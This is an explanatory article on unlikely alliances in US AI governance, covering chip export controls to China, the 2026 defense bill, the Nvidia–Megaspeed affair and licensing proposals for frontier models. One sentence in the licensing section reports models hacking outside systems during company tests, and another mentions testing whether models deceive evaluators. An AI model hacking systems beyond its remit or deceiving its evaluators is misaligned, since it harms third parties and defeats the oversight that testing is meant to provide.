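# Unexpected agreements between opposing camps in AI governance

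## The camps in the AI governance debate and three kinds of agreement between them

AI governance means the laws, standards and company rules for building, releasing and using artificial intelligence. In the United States, it grew from a specialist subject into an election issue between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the midterm elections of November 2026. The debate has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the public radio network NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies.

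With so many sides, unlikely allies are common. Ben Cumming handles communications for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In April 2026 Cumming told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". Cumming's job is to assemble that coalition, so the remark is partly promotional. Whether the four want the same thing or only dislike the same companies varies from one measure to the next, and it affects whether such an alliance can pass a law or only stop one.

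### What the camps argue about

Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model because newer models are more capable.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so outsiders could use that model only through services the company controlled. Training also takes compute, or processing power, which engineers often measure by counting floating-point operations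 (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

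Licensing and preemption are two legal devices that recur in this debate. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. More than 60 Trump allies asked for something close to it in May 2026, when they signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reports that they wanted mandatory testing and government approval before any company releases one of the most powerful systems. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws, California could no longer enforce its own.

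### Eight camps

Catastrophic-risk advocates want policy to prioritize the risk that advanced AI kills very many people or escapes human control. They ask for binding duties on frontier developers, especially safety testing. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, belongs to this camp. So does Dario Amodei, although his company, Anthropic, builds frontier models. Opponents call these advocates "doomers".

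Pause advocates share the fear and want governments to halt frontier development or prohibit superintelligence. Kaste (2025) featured one of them on NPR, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who thinks time is running out. Some people move into this camp from the wider one. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

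Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and see most regulation as the greater danger. Delay, in their view, costs cures and economic growth and may hand the lead to China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, are the best-known names. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the outlook to "effective accelerationism", a movement that began on Twitter in late 2022 and later merged into Silicon Valley's pro-Trump wing. (Justen works at a journalism center that a major funder of AI safety supports, and discloses it.)

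Security hawks judge AI policy first by whether it keeps the United States and its allies ahead of China. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, that are generally friendly to AI but oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese customers. Justen leaves hawks off the list of tribes because nearly everyone in Washington promises to "beat China", including those who want to sell the chips. That is a good reason to be wary of the slogan but a weaker reason to drop the camp, since some people do judge AI policy first by competition with China, while others use China only as a convenient argument.

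AI ethics critics prioritize the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They want companies to answer for those harms now, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Timnit Gebru, who researched bias in AI systems at Google until 2020, is a leading figure.

The antitrust progressives, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren, are close to them. They see concentrated corporate power as the main problem and competition law as a main remedy. The AI Now Institute, a research group, belongs partly to both camps. It argues that nobody can hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of firms like Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

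Open-weights advocates defend the right to publish and download trained models. They fear that a few companies, or a government, will control who may use AI. Public-interest technologists at Mozilla and companies with large commercial interests both hold this view. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

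Populists frame AI as a conflict between ordinary people and technology billionaires. They worry about jobs, electricity bills and surveillance, and they want government to take the people's side. Bannon speaks for right-wing populists. On the left, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages.

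### People who fit two camps, and camps that split parties

None of these camps corresponds to a political party. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found both parties internally divided before the midterms. In New York, a centrist Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to data center construction, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez pressed for a stronger law. Meanwhile, veterans of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, were demonstrating against data centers that a Republican White House wanted built. The American Conservative identifies three groups on the right: religious and populist skeptics, techno-optimists, and a large business-minded middle that includes most elected Republicans. It calls them "broad tendencies rather than rigid sects". Progressives are also divided. Jackson (2026) described a debate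 among organizers in Atlanta in which some argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others rejected the technology as irredeemably imperial.

Some individuals also hold positions from more than one camp. In a single post in July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, which catastrophic-risk advocates demand, and tighter controls on chips, which security hawks favor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who attacks big technology companies as a populist, has also introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon among the signatories of an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which puts a populist among the pause advocates. People also change camps. Eliezer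 Yudkowsky, who now wants to shut frontier AI down, wrote around 1998 that reaching superhuman intelligence as fast as possible was the purpose of life for the time being.

Other accounts divide the debate differently. Kate Gage (2026) lists six factions in *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide that Gage updated three days after the midterms.

| Gage's faction | What Gage reports about it | Nearest of the eight camps |
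|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; one federal law should replace state rules | Accelerationists |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; frontier labs need binding rules now | Catastrophic-risk advocates, pause advocates |
| AI Ethics | Has influence but spends nothing on elections | AI ethics critics |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI | Left-wing populists, antitrust progressives |
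| MAGA Populists | Trump-aligned voters who turned against data centers | Right-wing populists |
| Pragmatists | Shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns | None |

Gage follows money and votes, so it makes sense to separate populists by party and to group pause advocates under AI Safety. But the six-camp map has no separate category for security hawks or open-weights advocates, so an alliance over chip exports or published models would be hard to see on it. It does include the Pragmatists, who turn a coalition's wishes into statutory language and are missing from the list of eight.

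Gage's most useful point is that one label can cover groups that disagree. A public tracker of campaign spending sorts AI money into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" category includes both a network to which Anthropic gave $40 million and Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that by June 2024 everyone claimed to support "safety", but its meaning depended on the speaker. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier version of the Higher Ground guide, the word means extinction risk to one faction, bias to another, and child safety to a third, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguise for regulatory capture, the use of rules to protect established firms from competitors. Sacks made that charge against Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025, though Albergotti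 judged Clark sincere in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025).

The label "ethics" has the same problem. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that concern for people in the far future is an ethical position, and that reserving "safety" for extinction risks implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. Two camps can therefore sign the same statement but mean different things by it.

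### Same measure, same opponent, same premise

A 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, offers a simple explanation for unexpected alliances. It sorts experts into boosters, doomers and "realists" who worry about how powerful people will use AI, and argues that on almost every important question two of the three side against the other. Its main example is a June 2023 debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both argued that it does not. LeCun thought engineers would solve problems as they arose, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become such a threat in the near term and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation.

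According to the post, such alliances last because each side acts on deeply held beliefs. The beliefs do last, but the alliance depends on how the question is worded. LeCun and Mitchell are on opposite sides when the question is whether over-regulation is a bigger threat than under-regulation, as it is later in the post.

If each camp answers a yes-or-no question as a block, at least two of three camps must give the same answer, however little they have in common. With eight camps, at least four must. Some agreement is therefore inevitable, so the kind of agreement matters more than the fact that it exists.

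Camps may back the same measure for different reasons. Pause advocates and security hawks both support limits on chip exports to China. Pause advocates support them because scarce chips give governments a way to slow AI down, while the hawks want America to win the AI race.

Two camps may share only an opponent. In 2025, Bannon and Hawley, like Warren and Sanders, opposed a moratorium on state AI laws that Sacks and other accelerationists were pushing.

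Two camps may also start from the same premise and reach opposite conclusions. Accelerationists and pause advocates both expect AI to surpass human abilities, perhaps soon, but accelerationists want to speed up its development and pause advocates want to stop it. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to AI developers, is based on the prospect that AI will rapidly improve itself, which many accelerationists hope it will. This kind of agreement doesn't produce a joint bill, but it can still shape politics, because both camps tell legislators that AI is enormously important and argue with anyone who doubts it.

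### Stopping a bill and passing one

A blocking coalition is a set of groups that unite to stop a measure, even if they disagree on what should replace it. The alliance against the 2025 moratorium was a blocking coalition, and it succeeded when the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. An enacting coalition unites to pass a measure, so its members must agree on a text, including who enforces it and against whom.

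Casar and Bannon both say that Washington regulates AI too little, but they disagree about who should hold the power. Casar would write limits on corporate power into statute and fund regulators to enforce them, while Bannon would work through the president. They could easily oppose the same industry bill, but they would have to settle that disagreement to write a bill together.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has tried the harder task inside one party with the Trump America AI Act, which would create a single federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that every part of Trump's coalition except the big technology donors could support it. This was a prediction, as those groups had not yet agreed on a text.

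Four questions help to tell a strong agreement from a weak one. The first is what exactly the camps agreed on, since signing a statement takes less commitment than casting a vote. More than 50,000 people signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety reproduces. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", but it names no agency to enforce the ban and no test for deciding when either condition is met.

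Each agreement raises three questions: why each camp agreed, what would split them, and what happened afterward. Stated reasons are a start, but a company that sells chips and a volunteer who writes free software may sign the same letter about open weights with different interests at stake. Camps that agree would often split over a more detailed question, such as who issues a license or which models a rule covers. Even a 99 to 1 vote did not end the dispute over state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them.

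## Chip export controls: pause advocates and security hawks

In early December 2026, security hawks and pause advocates were close to a shared victory on chip exports to China. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Unlike an open letter, the legislation has deadlines and an agency to enforce them, but it serves the hawks better than the pause advocates.

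### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions start with a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted category. Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

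Whether a sale can go ahead then depends on the buyer's country. Exporters need a license to ship such chips to China, and for about three years BIS presumed it would refuse. A January 2026 rule replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Applicants must certify that American buyers have enough supply, submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China.

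Country-based export controls give buyers a reason to go through a third country. Since November 2023, BIS has required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but exporters came to doubt whether the requirement still applied. The Biden administration had moved it into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. A year later, BIS told exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement was still in force. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through operations in countries like Malaysia.

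Hardware also leaks through resale. In August 2026, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small onboard computer, inside a Russian cruise missile. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia said that it did not sell the Jetson line in Russia but that resale markets offered it. A Jetson is not a data center chip, so the case is weak evidence of how many of those are diverted, but it does show that a manufacturer may know little about where its products end up.

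A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on them in an overseas data center, and until November 2026 American export law mostly allowed this. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new rule narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by frontier training standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips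 over linked sites, and that data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies.

All of this depends on knowing where a chip is after it is sold, which location checks are meant to establish. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay.

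### What each camp wants from the controls

Hawks want export controls to give the United States a lead over China. In a July press release, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argued that advanced chips power the AI race and that its winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Scissors and Wong (2026), scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, likewise argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while it protects loopholes that China can exploit.

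Pause advocates want chips to be scarce because frontier training needs huge numbers of them. They also want a treaty, which needs a way for each side to confirm that the other is not secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors could track chips more easily than software because chips are physical objects, and the machines that make the best ones come from a handful of suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML.

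*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies this second argument to a bill. Rehman, a blogger who planned to join PauseAI UK's march in London that week, points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the record would help to verify a treaty later. The bill's Senate sponsor, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, is a China hawk who says smuggling and remote access are giving Beijing America's most advanced chips. Like Rehman, he wants location checks, but his aim is to keep those chips from China rather than to stop everybody.

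Anthropic falls between the two camps. Industry groups representing the major AI companies lobbied hard against the chip bills in 2026, with Anthropic the notable exception, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and the company competes with Chinese labs, so its stated fears and its commercial interests both give it reason to support export controls.

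### Redirecting chips or withholding them

The two camps disagree about what should happen to the compute that export controls deny to China. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 40, and a new control takes 10 units away from China. Those units could go to American buyers or to no one.

| Policy | US | China | Total | US lead | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
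| No new control | 100 | 40 | 140 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Redirect 10 units to US buyers | 110 | 30 | 140 | 80 | 3.7 |
| Withhold 10 units from everyone | 100 | 30 | 130 | 70 | 3.3 |

Hawks should prefer redirection because it gives America its largest lead, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. Pause advocates should prefer withholding because it is the only policy that lowers the total. They may even think redirection is worse than no control, since it leaves the total at 140 and gives 10 more units to the country already closest to superintelligence.

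Some catastrophic-risk advocates would side with security hawks in supporting chip export controls. They argue that American labs could pause for safety tests without losing to China if they were far enough ahead. Such a lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but it wouldn't require them to, and they might use the extra compute to go faster.

When buyers want more chips than the factories can make, an export ban is likely to redirect China's chips to other customers. Reaching the 130-unit outcome would require someone to cut production or leave chips idle, and none of the three bills bound for the defense package would do either. Pause advocates who support the bills are therefore getting a smaller Chinese frontier and perhaps a tracking system, but not fewer chips overall.

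### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defense bill

Congress took up redirection first, in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, another Banks bill, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate passed it as part of its defense bill, but the measure did not become law. Nvidia had lobbied to have it removed, with White House backing. In early December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met separately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lobbying to kill the bill, according to a later committee statement.

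Banks maintains that its core principles survive in the January 2026 rule on the H200. He is partly right, since the rule makes exporters certify that American buyers have enough supply. But the same rule let the H200 into China case by case after years of near-automatic refusal, a change that a security hawk would normally oppose.

Lawmakers proposed more bills in 2026. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Roll Call, The Korea Times, 2026) and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describe the bills' main terms.

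| Bill | Main terms | Support in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Banks leads in the Senate |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks on exported AI chips, and reports of diversion or tampering | Cotton leads in the Senate; a House committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 |
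| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match US limits on chipmaking equipment; otherwise US controls apply to their companies' equipment | Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers | The House passed it |

The House vote on remote access was 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Such a wide margin is rare in AI policy. It also shows that hawks did not need pause advocates' help to win votes, because Democrats had their own reasons. Warren, an antitrust progressive, backs all three bills in the defense package and objects to "tech billionaires" such as Huang influencing export policy.

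Banks's bill was drafted to suit the security hawks, who had the votes. It orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race against China, so pause advocates who support the whole bill also support a plan to win a race they want to stop.

The Chip Security Act is closer to common ground, but Rehman finds the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March too slow and too weak. Commerce would have a year to require basic security mechanisms, up from 180 days in a May 2025 draft. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for the department to assess them and two more to impose them. Imposing them would also be optional, because the newer text replaces "shall" with "may". Inspections are only one of several options, and the bill calls for them to be "periodic". Rehman would make them random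 or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, so that nobody can move the evidence first. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but a hawk could make most of these complaints too, since a slow deadline helps smugglers as much as reckless developers.

In July the three bills other than the Remote Access Security Act entered the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats then blocked the defense bill over Trump's war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Many Democrats who wanted the chip measures were thus holding up the bill that contained them. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter urging congressional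 leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out.

### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

A scandal then damaged the bills' best-known opponent. On November 8, 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair. News reports identified the other person as Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and suspect Megaspeed of helping China to obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned four days later, and leaders of both parties demanded investigations, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that the affair cast new light on Huang's long opposition to export controls.

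Huang was back within two weeks, after Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that his return prompted lawmakers of both parties to ask for tougher limits. Federal investigators were looking into whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

The administration released its new remote-access rule on November 15 without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the agency's rule. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under attack over his department's oversight of Nvidia, and senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

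The affair sped up an agreement that already existed in Congress. The 42 to 0 committee vote came in March, eight months before people outside Nvidia began discussing Megaspeed and espionage. In November, siding with Nvidia became politically riskier. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, and Talking Points Memo reported that a bill might pass with enough votes to override a veto.

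Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported Scott's first sign of support on December 3, the day Huang testified before the committee. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the earlier bill and asked whether he now supported it. Earlier that week, Nvidia had announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its processors for government audits.

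None of this had become law by December 4. Leaders had yet to release the final defense bill, both chambers would have to vote on it, and Trump would have to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing and predicted a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips.

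### The talks between Trump and Xi

The alliance would be harder to maintain if chip controls became part of negotiations with China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats demanded votes on the chip bills. Chuck Schumer, their leader, accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls. Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by statute so that it would not depend on talks with Beijing. The White House replied that it had built the strictest export control regime in modern history.

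The September summit led to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported at the time. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). If he offered to loosen chip controls in return, that month's policy did not reflect it, because the remote-access rule tightened them.

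The two camps have not yet had to choose between keeping the controls and trading them for a pause, but it is fairly clear that they would disagree. A pause that bound only American companies would leave Chinese labs free to continue, so pause advocates need China to sign on. Rehman hopes that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 to broker a pause treaty. Access to chips is one of the few things the United States has that China badly wants. If Xi offered a verified halt to frontier training in exchange for H200s or even Blackwells, a consistent pause advocate would have to consider it, provided that inspectors could see what the chips were doing. A security hawk would object that the president was giving up America's lead for a promise that China might not keep.

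The AI OVERWATCH Act would put the ban on Blackwell-class chip sales into statute, so Trump could not quickly trade it away. That is much of its appeal to hawks and Democrats, but it would constrain him equally in negotiations over a pause. The ban's 18-month limit reduces this conflict, because Congress could renew the ban or let it lapse once it knew what China was offering. Still, for pause advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years, 18 months is a long time for the US to be unable to offer chip sales in exchange for a pause.

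### Do the controls backfire?

Huang has long argued that blocking Nvidia from China gives the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese rivals, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. If he is right, controls speed up the self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. The progress of Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi under the controls lends his argument some support.

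Washington's decision to relax controls on the H200 provides a partial test of whether the controls are pushing China toward its own chips. Nvidia said the licenses it received in May had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter. By December it had stopped selling licensed H200s there. If reopening the market did not bring customers back, the controls can't be the only reason China is turning to domestic chips. At the same time, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington closed that route, which suggests that they did not yet find domestic ones good enough. Introl, a data center vendor, cites data suggesting that controls have widened America's lead in compute.

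Hawks also support the MATCH Act, which would make it harder for China to equip its own chip factories. But the bill depends on allies cooperating or giving in to pressure, and the Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier version banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened that part to require American permission.

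Chinese self-sufficiency would hurt pause advocates more than hawks. Suppose China replaces the 10 lost units with its own chips. Redirection then leaves America with 110 and China with 40. The ratio still rises slightly in the hawks' favor, from 2.5 to 2.75, but the world total also rises, from 140 to 150. Under withholding, the total returns to 140. In both cases, the 10 new units would come from factories outside American jurisdiction, without the location checks that were supposed to make a treaty enforceable.

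The other objection is that controls damage the cooperation a treaty would need. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States in July to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The industry council made the related argument in its letter that mandatory tracking would reinforce the belief that American products cannot be trusted. Beijing did agree to an AI dialogue in September with the controls in force and stricter ones before Congress, so they have not prevented talks. But a treaty would require more trust than a dialogue does. It would probably also need a chip register that both governments could inspect, and Beijing cannot check the records the Commerce Department keeps to catch Chinese buyers. Pause advocates have a reason to ask for a shared register, but hawks have a reason to refuse one because they want to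 know where China's chips are without showing China where America's are.

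## Opposition to licensing AI models

Licensing would limit what AI developers can do with the chips they buy, whereas chip controls limit which chips they can buy. Accelerationists, open-weights advocates, startup investors and many AI ethics critics have opposed licensing since 2023, and Congress has never enacted it. In June 2026 the Trump administration began controlling the release of frontier models anyway. Critics on the left and right objected, but some wanted a proper statute and others wanted no government control over releases.

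### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made licensing a national issue at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Asked by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana what he would do, Altman said he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also take licenses away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, also called for a regulator and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and wanted government to regulate AI "at the point of risk", through rules for particular uses, as the Associated Press reported in *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated*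 (2023).

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what a license might involve. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim.

In their design, a developer might need two licenses. Before a large training run, it would apply for a development license and have to show, for example, that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of risks and incidents, and had assessed the dangers of the run. During and after training, it would test whether the model could do things like design a biochemical weapon or deceive its evaluators, and outside experts would also examine the model. To release the model widely, the developer would need a deployment license, which it would keep only as long as it met the safety standards.

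Deployment licenses resemble drug approval. Development licenses are less common, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley announced their own framework on September 8, 2023. The text, published by Blumenthal's office, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models "(e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A license would have required programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement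 powers.

The two proposals differed over which models to cover. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive, while the senators named one of those systems, GPT-4, as an example of a model to license. A rule that used GPT-4 as a fixed threshold would cover more developers every year, including many whose models nobody considers dangerous.

### The case for a license

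In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy "wholeheartedly" supported licenses for models like GPT-4. The best argument for licenses is that they apply before harm occurs, while fines and lawsuits come after it. Acting afterward works tolerably well for a faulty product that a company can recall and pay for, but badly if a model has helped someone make a pathogen or a thief has copied the weights.

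The same reasoning supports requiring a license to train a model. Developers use models internally and show them to testers long before releasing them to the public, so a rule that takes effect at release would miss this earlier use. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during the companies' own tests. A deployment license would not have applied because no customers were involved.

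Supporters of licensing also doubt that developers can keep voluntary promises when they face competition. A developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a licensing requirement would impose the delay on both.

### What the opponents feared

Supporters of licensing and open-weights advocates agree that published weights cannot be recalled. Supporters see this as a reason to check a model before release. Open-weights advocates point out that letting an agency suspend a license assumes the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but Meta cannot retrieve a copy of Llama from someone's laptop.

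*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that closed companies will always find a license easier to comply with because they can monitor their users and cut them off. It concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones, and would accept outside evaluation before release if necessary. An October 2023 joint statement organized by Mozilla, whose signatories included Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, argued more broadly that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

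The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Under licensing, a developer must show that a model is safe enough, whereas the AI Frontiers commentary would permit open models by default and restrict one only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk. If tests are inconclusive, licensing keeps a possibly harmless model off the market, while the commentary's approach allows an irreversible release.

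Startups and their investors worried more about cost. If a license cost $10 million a year in testing, audits and lawyers, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million. Marc Andreessen, in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, accused some of the executives calling for regulation of wanting a government-protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, so it had money at stake too.

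A high licensing threshold would exempt most startups, because few of them train frontier models. But if fewer companies could afford to build such models, startups would have fewer suppliers to buy from, and perhaps no open model good enough to use instead.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that a license would benefit incumbents and that the government could not enforce it. The two claims are in tension, because a rule that nobody obeys cannot protect incumbents from competition. Both could be partly true if the license binds companies with offices and bank accounts but not anonymous developers or foreign labs. It would then keep out legitimate rivals and still let dangerous models through, although an incumbent's license would be worth less as more of those models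 appeared.

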